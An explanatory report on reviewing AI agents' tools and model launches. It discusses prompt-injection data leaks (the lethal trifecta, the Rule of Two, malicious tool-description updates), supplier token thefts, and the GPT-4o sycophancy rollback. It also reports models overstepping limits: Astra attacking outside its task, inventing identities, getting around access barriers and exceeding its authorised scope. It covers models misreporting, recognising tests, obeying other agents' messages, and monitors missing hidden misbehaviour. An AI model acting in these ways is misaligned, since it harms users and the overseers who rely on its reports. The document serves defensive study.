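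If she finds no high-risk changes, as many as 6% of the self-service changes, or nearly 60, could still be high-risk by the rule of three. A clean audit can't show whether the questionnaire missed two dangerous changes or dozens, so a manager who reports it as proof that the sorting works is claiming far too much.

Audits become more useful over time. After ten such batches, the developer would have about a 64% chance of having found at least one missed change. At a 5% sampling rate, a single find suggests there may be around twenty others. The developer should then identify which question failed to catch the change and recheck earlier changes with the same answers.

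The developer can also focus its audits where it expects to find misses. Suppose it suspects that most are among the 100 changes that let an agent read text from outside the company. If both missed changes are in that group, 39 audits there have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. The ten remaining audits should still be chosen at random, in case the suspicion is wrong.

A stricter questionnaire would miss fewer dangerous changes but send more harmless ones to reviewers. If reviewers received 95 changes a month instead of 80, the average wait would rise from 1.5 days to 6. Some teams would then describe their changes more favourably to avoid the queue, and the developer could miss more dangerous changes than before.

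### A hundred sandboxes or one

The value formula treats each change separately, but changes that rely on the same default can fail together. Suppose 100 research teams each build their own sandbox, and each sandbox has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The developer could instead give them all one shared sandbox with the same chance of failing. The expected number of teams affected per year is one in either case, but a failure of the shared sandbox would affect all 100 teams at once.

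| Illustrative outcome in one year | 100 independent sandboxes | One shared sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of teams affected | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one team is affected | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are affected at once | Practically zero | 1% |

If a single escape could be disastrous, the shared sandbox is much safer. If the developer can handle a few escapes but not a hundred on the same night, separate sandboxes are safer. The developer can also put its best engineers on a shared sandbox, which might reduce the 1%.

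Separate sandboxes are also rarely independent. The teams may use the same operating system, copy the same template or trust the same package service, as OpenAI's teams did before the Hugging Face incident. One flaw can then affect them all, which nuclear engineers call common-cause failure. A handbook from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes a case at the Sequoyah plant in 1998, when the packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. The two kinds of pump were supposed to back each other up, but they had a similar part.

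The beta factor model, the simplest method in the handbook, divides each component's chance of failure into two parts. A fraction called beta covers causes that make the whole group fail at once, and the rest covers failures that affect that component alone. If beta is 10% for the hundred sandboxes, each has a 0.9% chance of failing by itself, and there is a 0.1% chance that all of them fail together. If the sandboxes were independent, the chance of all of them failing together would be practically zero.

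In its own models, the NRC uses a more detailed method, whose numbers it can calculate directly from records of past failures. The beta factor model ignores cases where only some of the group fail, but the agency thinks it may be useful when data are scarce, as they are for AI sandboxes. An AI developer would have to guess beta, but it can look for the causes the handbook lists, such as a common design, environment or maintenance. A beta of 10% is probably too low if the same three engineers update all hundred sandboxes on the same afternoon.

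Reviewers should also consider failures that would affect many teams at once when deciding where to spend their time. Suppose a failure of the shared sandbox would cost each of the 100 teams $100,000, or $10 million in total. If 200 hours of review would find 60% of the flaws behind the 1% chance of failure, the review is worth $300 an hour. That is eight times the value of reviewing one more tool behind good defaults, without counting the extra harm if staff have to deal with a hundred escapes at once.

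## What approving tools one at a time misses

A reviewer who approves a new tool for the imagined developer's agents usually sees it by itself, as it works that day. She doesn't see which other tools an agent will use with it, how its supplier will change it next year, or which tools staff have connected without asking her.

### Three sound tools and one leak

Suppose the support team's ticket agent, which already posts summaries, now also answers questions from support staff. To answer them, it uses three tools that reviewers approved in different months. One reads tickets, another looks up a customer's address and payment history, and the third opens web pages so that the agent can check product manuals.

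Each tool does what its owner declared, and each reviewer could have been right about the tool she reviewed. But a stranger could now write a ticket that tells the agent to look up other customers and pass their details to a website he controls. The ticket tool would bring in the instruction, the account tool would supply the data, and the web tool would send it out.

A company with 50 tools has 1,225 possible pairs (50 × 49 / 2). At half an hour each, checking them all would take about 610 hours, three-quarters of the 800 hours the developer's reviewers have in a month. But this leak needs three tools, and 50 tools make 19,600 groups of three. Checking those groups would take the same reviewers about a year, and a 51st tool would add another 1,225 groups.

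It is more practical to give each tool a few labels when it joins the registry, and have software compare the labels, than to have reviewers check the sets of tools that agents have. With three yes-or-no labels, 50 tools need 150 answers, and each new tool needs three more. Agents' sets are far fewer than the possible combinations, but a set changes whenever somebody adds a tool, and an agent that can pick from the whole registry chooses its own set.

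### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed the best-known rule about combinations. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he warns against giving one agent all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

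An agent with all three can leak data through prompt injection, and removing any one blocks the leak. For example, the support team could drop the web tool or let it open only the product manual site.

Suppliers have promptly fixed most of the leaks that researchers found in individual products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. As Willison points out, this doesn't help a user who combines tools from different suppliers, because no single supplier controls the whole set. MCP makes it very easy to combine tools in this way.

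Security researchers at PromptArmor demonstrated a leak of this kind in 2025 with Antigravity, Google's programming tool. According to *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* on Willison's weblog, instructions on a web page led the tool's AI model to gather credentials and code from the user's files and send them out through a browser. A programming tool has to read files, and a browser helps it consult documentation, so a reviewer who considered file access and the browser separately would have had little reason to refuse either. The demonstration shows that the leak was possible, but not how often attackers have managed one.

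A reviewer would have had a better chance of spotting the risk in GitHub's MCP server. Researchers showed in 2025 that it combined all three capabilities by itself, since it could read strangers' comments, open private code and publish changes. Anyone who knew the rule could have seen this from the server's list of functions.

Software can apply the rule only if the labels are right, and the third one is easy to get wrong. A tool that loads an image or opens a web page seems only to read, but its request can also carry information out. So can a link that the agent gives a user, if the user clicks it. An owner could honestly label the web tool "read-only", and the check would fail. The developer would do better to have the gateway block every outside address except those on a list, because that limit doesn't depend on anyone's description of the tool.

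A different objection is that the rule excludes much of what people want agents for. In *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, Bowley gives customer records and invoices as examples of private data, and customers' emails and suppliers' documents as examples of untrusted text. Most office work involves both and usually ends with someone sending a reply. An agent that answers customers' questions about their bills needs all three capabilities.

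Some suppliers offer filters that are supposed to detect malicious text, which would let a company keep all three. Willison is very suspicious of them, and says that catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security. If each new wording of an attack has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter is still worth having as an extra layer, but it is a poor reason to approve a combination that would otherwise be unacceptable.

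### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a rule for designing agents. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

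An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions. The main difference from Willison's rule is that C includes making changes. If a stranger tricks an agent into deleting customer records, the agent has done serious harm without sending anything out.

The original ticket agent has A and B, because tickets contain both strangers' text and customers' details. Meta would let such an agent send messages to trusted recipients, or to others after a person has checked the draft. Posting to one fixed channel of support staff fits this fairly well, as long as the platform removes links from the summaries. The web tool doesn't fit, but the agent could look up manuals in a separate session that contains no customer data.

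This check could become a secure default. Meta suggests that tools declare which of the three properties they have, so that the platform can allow an action, refuse it or ask for approval. This could catch much of what separate approvals miss, and reviewers would need to see only the combinations that break the rule. Meta gives worked examples but no measurements, so it isn't clear how many leaks the rule prevents or how many useful agents it blocks.

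Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram of the rule, which labels every pair of properties "Safe". That label is too generous. The OpenAI agent that misread an instruction and disabled security alerts needed no untrustworthy input to do so. The ticket agent could follow the rule and still post a stranger's false alarm. Meta is more careful in its text, where it says that the rule doesn't deal with agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in an agent's answers.

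Supervision is also weaker than it sounds. Meta acknowledges that users may approve actions without checking them, and that human approval works poorly for background tasks. Suppliers are moving towards fewer confirmations. Willison notes in a later version of his collection that Anthropic has made auto mode, a form of automatic approval, the default on several plans for its programming tool, Claude Code. Meta hopes that other AI systems will eventually supervise agents, but for now it prefers human approval and ordinary software limits.

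The rule can also fail when agents pass text to one another, because it applies to one session at a time. Suppose the ticket agent posts a summary in staff chat, where a purchasing agent that can email suppliers reads it. The purchasing agent seems to satisfy the rule, because only employees and approved agents write in the chat. But if the summary repeats a malicious instruction from a ticket, the purchasing agent may follow it and send a supplier confidential information.

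For one kind of agent, Meta suggests filtering text by who wrote it. Here, the platform would also have to mark anything an agent writes after reading a ticket as untrustworthy. A reviewer would be unlikely to notice this problem unless she knew about both agents.

### When an approved tool changes

The security researcher Beurer-Kellner (2025) describes a supplier that publishes a useful tool, waits until people trust it, and then adds malicious instructions to its description. MCP lets an agent's software fetch tool descriptions again, so the agent can read the new instructions without the user seeing them. A reviewer who approved the original description could not have found anything wrong with it.

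A change inside the company can be just as important. If someone moves a folder of contracts to a place that the ticket agent's service account can already read, the account's credential stays the same but now gives access to the contracts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions a company has authorised.

A new model can also make an old permission more dangerous. Suppose the ticket agent has always been able to search ten years of closed tickets, but its model only looked at the latest ones. With the same tool and credential, a better model might search the whole archive to solve a difficult case, find a password that a customer once pasted in, and try it.

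The developer has three main ways to deal with changes to a tool after its approval. Version pinning keeps agents on the version that a reviewer approved. Renewed approval sends a tool back to a reviewer when something about it changes. Expiry ends an approval on a set date unless somebody renews it.

| What changes | Version pinning | Renewed approval | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier rewrites a tool's description | Blocks the new text | Works if the reviewer spots the harmful sentence | Leaves the new text in use until the date |
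| A supplier changes software on its own machines | Has no effect | Works if somebody tells the reviewer | May bring the change to light at renewal |
| A credential gains access to more data | Has no effect | Works if the platform reports the wider access | Ends the access if nobody renews it |
| A better model uses an old permission in a new way | Has no effect | Works if a new model triggers a review | Ends the permission if nobody renews it |

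Pinning is the easiest to automate, and it would stop Beurer-Kellner's attack without a reviewer's help. But an agent pinned to an old version also misses later security fixes, so somebody has to approve updates quickly. Pinning also has little effect on a service the supplier runs itself, because the supplier can keep the description the same and change everything behind it.

Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites, shows how much of a service can change after a customer approves it. Salesloft bought the company behind it in 2024, according to The Record. In February, March and May 2026, Salesloft's *Trust Center*, a public page of security information, announced new subprocessors (other companies that handle customers' data for the supplier) for its services, including Drift. By May 2026, a customer that approved Drift in 2023 would have been relying on a different owner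 and at least three more companies. These changes may all have been harmless, but checking the software's version would not have revealed them. A reviewer assigned to read the supplier's notices could have learned about them.

Renewed approval depends on someone noticing the change and reading it carefully. If each of the developer's 50 tools changes once a month, reviewers get 50 more requests a month, and most will be for spelling corrections or new options that nobody uses. A reviewer could easily approve, without much thought, a new sentence instructing agents to include "relevant background" with every request. The platform can help by showing reviewers only the words that changed and by rerunning the tool's tests.

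Expiry can catch a change that nobody noticed, but possibly much too late. With a 90-day limit, a harmful change made at a random time stays in use for 45 days on average. Companies often avoid expiry because it interrupts working connections. Limio, a software supplier, tells customers to keep the Salesforce setting that keeps its access valid until someone revokes it, so that the integration stays connected. Access can then easily outlast the reason for granting it.

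A better default would be to remove permissions an agent hasn't used for, say, 60 days. The ticket agent would then have lost its access to the archive before the better model arrived. The developer's reviewers probably wouldn't have removed that access themselves, since the older model had given them no reason to worry. This default doesn't affect permissions the agent uses every day, so the developer still has to test the new model with those.

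### Drift and its customers

Drift also shows what can happen when a tool's supplier is broken into. Many companies had connected the chatbot to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held a token for each connection. Between March and June 2025 an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. The intruder later got into Drift's systems and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts from customers began by 8 August and lasted until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

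It is unclear how many companies lost data. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that over 700 organisations were potentially affected (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*), while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had publicly confirmed that the theft affected them. Companies that lost data have good reasons to keep quiet, so 22 is almost certainly too low, but some of the 700 may have lost nothing.

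Cloudflare (2025) published the most useful account by a customer. It had chosen Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch, so a registry would have listed the tool as approved. The intruder first used Drift's access to Cloudflare's records on 12 August, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August. It searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its own services, which customers sometimes paste into requests for help. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

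Cloudflare then disconnected every outside integration from Salesforce. It reconnected them one at a time with new credentials and stricter controls, and began changing those credentials every week. Weekly changes are better than none, but the intruder copied the cases less than five days after first getting in. An intruder who is still inside the supplier's systems can also steal each new credential as it arrives.

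Another default, accepting a supplier's token only from the supplier's own network addresses, might well have stopped this theft. Salesloft had a list of Drift's addresses and told customers to treat any use of a Drift token from another address as suspect. Google's list of signs of the attack includes the addresses that the intruder used against Cloudflare. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions, although they wouldn't stop an intruder working from inside the supplier's systems. They also cause trouble when a supplier changes its addresses, so many integrations relax them, according to Limio's guide.

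A reviewer at Cloudflare could have asked whether a website chatbot needed access to the full text of every support case, even though she could not have known about the break-in at Salesloft. The experience of Elastic, a software company that also used Drift, suggests this question matters. Its Salesforce records were unaffected, and it found only one exposed email account, which it had connected to Drift's email feature. Larsen and colleagues confirm that the intruder could use this feature to reach only the accounts that customers had set up to work with Drift.

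### A sign-up at Vercel

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, had a different problem in April 2026, involving a tool it had never bought. Vercel (2026) traces the incident to Context.ai, a small AI supplier whose product a Vercel employee used.

According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee appears to have used a company Google account to sign up for the tool, a consumer product that let AI agents work in a person's other applications. The employee granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have allowed. An intruder who had broken into Context.ai used a stolen token to get into the employee's Google account, and from there reached some of Vercel's internal systems. These systems held customers' application settings, including passwords and other credentials.

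Context.ai and Vercel agree on the main point, that access to one employee's account led to access to customers' data. Context.ai also points to Vercel's settings, but it has an obvious interest in doing so, and Vercel's bulletin doesn't discuss them.

Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later a few more accounts, but gave no total. It also said the break-in at Context.ai could have affected the tool's hundreds of users at many organisations.

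Context.ai had noticed the intruder in March, brought in investigators and closed the product. But it didn't recognise until 19 April, partly thanks to information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. A company therefore can't count on a supplier to warn it in time, particularly if the supplier doesn't regard it as a customer.

After the incident, Vercel introduced stronger defaults for stored settings and made its activity log easier to use. It closed the incident in October. The intruder had read only settings that customers had not marked as sensitive, so treating every setting as sensitive by default would probably have prevented much of the damage.

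An earlier safeguard would have been to block outside applications from company accounts until an administrator approved them. If Context.ai's account is right, this would have stopped the employee from connecting the tool. As far as the two accounts of the incident show, nobody asked for a review, so no reviewer had a chance to object to "Allow All", which would have been hard to miss.

Salesforce adopted a similar default in September 2025. Its *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) explains that most users can no longer use an application that an administrator hasn't installed. Salesforce Ben, a website about the company's products, connects the change with attacks that tricked employees into granting access, so it wasn't simply a response to Drift. Most people who had already authorised an application could keep using it, which avoids suddenly breaking tools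 that staff rely on but leaves the riskiest old permissions in place.

The imagined developer should therefore list the permissions its staff have already granted to outside tools, and cancel any that nobody can justify. It can get most of this list from its Google and Salesforce accounts without asking anyone. The list won't include tools that employees use by pasting text into a website, and a strict block may lead more of them to do that. A support worker who needs help with a presentation that day won't wait a week for a reviewer, so the registry needs to include a decent approved tool she can use immediately.

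## Harms that no automatic check was written for

A perfect score on the imagined developer's test conversations would be weak evidence about any harm the test writers hadn't considered. Ziosi and colleagues say that developers have to look beyond the uses they intend, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A developer can also know about a harm but have no test for it on release day, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

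### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with users far too readily, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

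In this kind of training, several reward signals score a model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial in its own test, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Testing each change separately therefore had the same weakness as approving each tool separately. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

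OpenAI checked the update before releasing it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
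| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return each day |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model's behaviour felt right | Some testers thought it slightly off |

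The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the testers discussed the problem without formally giving it as a reason to delay. Either way, OpenAI gave the good figures more weight than the unease of a few experts.

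OpenAI spent the next two days watching how people used the update, and by Sunday it had seen enough to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The withdrawal was fast, but ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

The version OpenAI restored, from late March, had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included this one, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

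### Why good checks gave the wrong answer

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its own rules for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were working on related problems. OpenAI could have had one, since Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and it would probably have caught the April update. But it would have worked only because people had already named and studied sycophancy, and a company can't count on the next fault being known in advance.

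Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the human checks on the basis of the automated tests and the user trial. This is the most convincing explanation. OpenAI has people talk to each model to find problems that the other checks miss, so their concerns are most valuable when the other results look good. The company gains very little from having testers if it acts on their concerns only when the other results also show a problem.

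This is easier to see in hindsight, though. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it hasn't said how often testers were uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they had objected to all five, managers could have learned almost nothing from an objection. A developer could check how well testers predict problems by recording each tester's opinion before launch and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

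The third possible cause is that OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle. It didn't announce the update proactively and published thin release notes. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". But OpenAI still put the update through automated tests, expert testing and a user trial, far more than most changes get on a self-service path. It reserves red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for frontier models and risky new features. Red teaming might not have helped much here, because the users who were harmed weren't trying to make the model misbehave.

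The March version is a problem for all three explanations. Neither account mentions anyone objecting to it before its release. Small increases in flattery may have added up unnoticed, as small increases in a model's abilities can.

### What OpenAI promised and what it measured

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would act on testers' impressions if necessary, even when a user trial looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

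OpenAI's promise to act on its testers' impressions could do more good than a new test because it covers harms that nobody has measured. It is also much harder for outsiders to verify. They would need to know about a launch that OpenAI delayed because its testers were uneasy, and companies rarely announce such delays.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on the model it released that August, includes new tests for sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages, where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040. In an early trial with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

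OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way may learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic, so the figures from real conversations are somewhat better evidence than the fixed test, at least if OpenAI scored the two differently.

Less than three months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported two more tests, for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran both tests on the August version of its default model and an October update. The share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7% to 97.6% on the emotional reliance test and from 27.3% to 92.6% on the mental health test.

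OpenAI built both tests from cases that its models were handling badly, so ordinary users would have received bad answers far less often than the models gave them in testing. Still, a model that OpenAI had deliberately made less flattering failed nearly three-quarters of the difficult mental health cases. OpenAI couldn't have known this at launch because it hadn't yet written the test. Other gaps took longer to fill, and OpenAI's reports didn't include a dedicated set of tests for users under 18 until August 2026.

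A low sycophancy score may also miss some kinds of sycophancy. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes research from October 2026 that found separate patterns inside language models for flattery, for agreeing just to please the user, and for agreeing with good reason. The researchers could strengthen or weaken one without much effect on the others. A chatbot trained to stop calling people geniuses could therefore still abandon a correct answer when they object.

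Recent tests suggest that many models give way when users express doubts about climate change. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini* mentions a report on the subject by UNESCO and University College London. Qubit's *Az AI-modellek minimális nyomásra is lelkes klímaszkeptikussá válnak* (2026) says that all 15 models the researchers tested for excessive agreement did badly, and that they gave way at the first sceptical question in eight cases out of ten. When TechRadar's reporter tried ChatGPT, it kept broadly to the science, even while it apologised for being defensive. That was one person's experiment, but it shows how much the result can depend on who is asking and how.

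The large developers now measure sycophancy. БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* reports that Google's newest Gemini model misses the company's own target.

### Four harms that are hard to specify

A new kind of model behaviour usually has no test because nobody has seen it before. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began measuring whether agents look for other agents and obey their messages. In one such test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol followed improper instructions from a message board in 52% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI's staff had also noticed agents contacting other agents that were working for the same user in Codex. They noticed this before any automatic check could have, and OpenAI says that none of these measurements cover it. The behaviour may be harmless, or even useful.

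Slow harm is also difficult to catch, because every answer in a conversation may look acceptable on its own. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

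OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to it more. For Astra, OpenAI had simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and graded every answer instead of only the last. This clearly improves on testing single replies, but it can't reproduce months in which someone gradually stops seeing friends.

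A chatbot can also harm people who never use it. Researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 questions in which someone describes manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it, and asks for approval. In one, a user tells their parents about a brother's risky investments and a sister's impulsive spending, then asks if it isn't natural for the parents to trust the user more than their siblings. Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, called this "healthy and mature", while Anthropic's Claude pointed out several warning signs. The chatbots objected in nine out of ten cases, but some agreed with the user when the case was morally ambiguous.

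БНТ Новини also cites a Stanford study in which people who had discussed a conflict with a very flattering chatbot were less willing to apologise. The brother and sister might be worse off, but they don't take part in OpenAI's user trials or rate the answer; the user does, and is probably delighted with it. The same gap exists when agents cause the harm. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the Australian government and the United Nations found that OpenAI's agents had used methods on their websites that were similar to those in the Hugging Face attack, but less extensive.

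Whether a product should exist at all is the hardest question to turn into a test. In 2020, OpenAI let an app called Replika use its language model to create chatbot friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users said they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thought letting Replika use the model was risky, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its technology for adult content.

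A safety test could have measured how Replika's chatbots responded to a suicidal user, but it could not have determined whether it was right to sell companionship to people who might come to depend on it. A better chatbot might have made the dependence worse. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic conversations for adults. It said it would ask a new council of outside experts how these might affect users' well-being. Experts consulted after an announcement can suggest limits, but they are much less likely to persuade the company to drop the idea.

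### What human reviewers get wrong

Developers could give more decisions to people in response, but people also miss a lot. In 2025, OpenAI used an AI model to check factual claims in ChatGPT's answers, and had humans check the same claims independently. The humans and the model agreed on 75% of the claims. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the model tended to correctly identify more of the factual errors than the humans had.

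These claims were either true or false. Two reviewers would probably disagree more often about whether an answer is too flattering or a product idea is unwise. Some testers of GPT-4o worried about its tone, while others who had talked to the same model apparently noticed nothing wrong. A launch decision could therefore depend on which testers were working that week.

Specialists also find different problems depending on what they test. Astra never attacked forbidden targets in OpenAI's own hacking exercises, but the AI Security Institute, a British government body, built a different simulation based on recent cases of models attacking public software projects. In that simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes inventing identities to deceive the software's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 in 500.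 Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated, so it isn't clear that it would do the same in reality. But OpenAI's own exercises alone would have given a considerably more reassuring picture.

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra before release. It found little misbehaviour, but in about half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning identified the situation as a test. Apollo concluded that its low figures were not substantial evidence either way.

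Reviewers also get tired. In a study by He and colleagues, reviewers approved more changes without comment as their workload grew. Even automated tests depend on people setting them up correctly. OpenAI published some of Astra's health scores on 3 September 2026 and corrected them on 22 September because of a configuration mistake.

Pressure to launch may be the most serious problem, because it pushes every reviewer in the same direction. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A tester who said the next version was too warm would have been arguing against a new company-wide goal.

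### Trial releases

A developer can limit how many people a bad update reaches by giving it to a small group first and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. The GPT-4o trial shows that what the developer measures also matters. OpenAI looked at ratings and usage, and flattery improved both. In the GPT-5 trial, OpenAI measured sycophancy directly and got a useful answer from the same kind of experiment.

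Detecting rare harms requires very large trials. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, about seven people in a trial of 10,000 would show such signs even if the new version had no effect. If the new version increased the number by half, the developer would see ten or eleven, and the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size with a standard statistical test, the developer would need about 112,000 people on each version. The trial would also have to last long enough for the harm to develop.

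A developer can also estimate some risks before anyone uses the model. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the mix of conversations people had with an earlier model to predict how often the new one would break particular content policies. OpenAI says this method can predict very large increases. But a developer can count violations only if it already has a policy against the harm.

### People who can stop a launch

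Open-ended testing by experts is the best remedy for harms that nobody has specified, provided someone acts on the findings. OpenAI acted on safety findings when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, even though its developer conference was a day away. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model exceeded its authorised scope and fell short on telling users what it had done.

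However, this decision didn't test the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, so Jain could cite figures. The harder case is a model that scores well but makes experienced testers uneasy, at a company where the chief executive can overrule them.

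Those judgements can also involve trade-offs. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, which users want, but also more likely to carry on without permission.

A developer could let any two expert testers delay a launch by a week without proving that something is wrong. During that week, other staff would try to find examples of what worried the testers or a rough way to measure it. A week is short enough for testers to use this power occasionally and for managers to accept the delay. If managers then launched despite the testers' concerns, they would have to record why.

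### Tests that come from incidents

OpenAI has written tests based on several of its failures, including the GPT-4o update, the Hugging Face incident and the misbehaviour of its long-running research model. This is worth doing, but somebody usually has to suffer a harm before a test for it is written. If the harm is slow, it may take months before anyone connects the cases.

A test also becomes less informative once a developer trains its models to pass it. OpenAI wrote some of Astra's tests after training finished, which makes them better evidence. In one, the model ran into a barrier during office work, such as an access-denied message. Astra still tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs, though this was a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 64%. A developer could reserve a few tests like this for each release and replace them regularly.

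### AI models as reviewers

AI reviewers can read far more than people can, without tiring. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final step of each, and used an AI monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as serious and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Even if all of Astra's flags were mistaken, the monitor raised serious false alarms in only about 0.06% of its runs. But at the highest level of severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan, every alarm outside artificial tests has so far been false. If real cases are extremely rare, most alarms will be false even with a good monitor. However, staff who have only ever seen false alarms may respond slowly to a real one.

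How much the monitor misses matters more, and it can't be worked out from the number of flags. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning tends to reveal less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As an invented example, suppose all the flags were correct, but the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's. The real totals would then be about 91 and 85, so Astra would be hardly any better. A difference in detection rates could therefore produce much of the apparent improvement, although OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better.

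An AI reviewer may also share the faults of the model it reviews. If both were trained on feedback from people who prefer agreeable answers, the reviewer may fail to flag flattery. This is more likely when a developer uses its own models as graders, as OpenAI often does. Using another company's model could help, as the different answers from Qwen and Claude about the brother and sister suggest, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because most developers train on similar text and many use similar kinds of human feedback.

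People therefore need to read some of the conversations that the AI reviewer passed, as well as those it flagged, because reading only the flagged ones would show them its false alarms but not the harms it missed. The imagined developer could choose a few hundred passed conversations at random each month, include some that lasted for weeks, and give them to readers who don't know what the reviewer decided.
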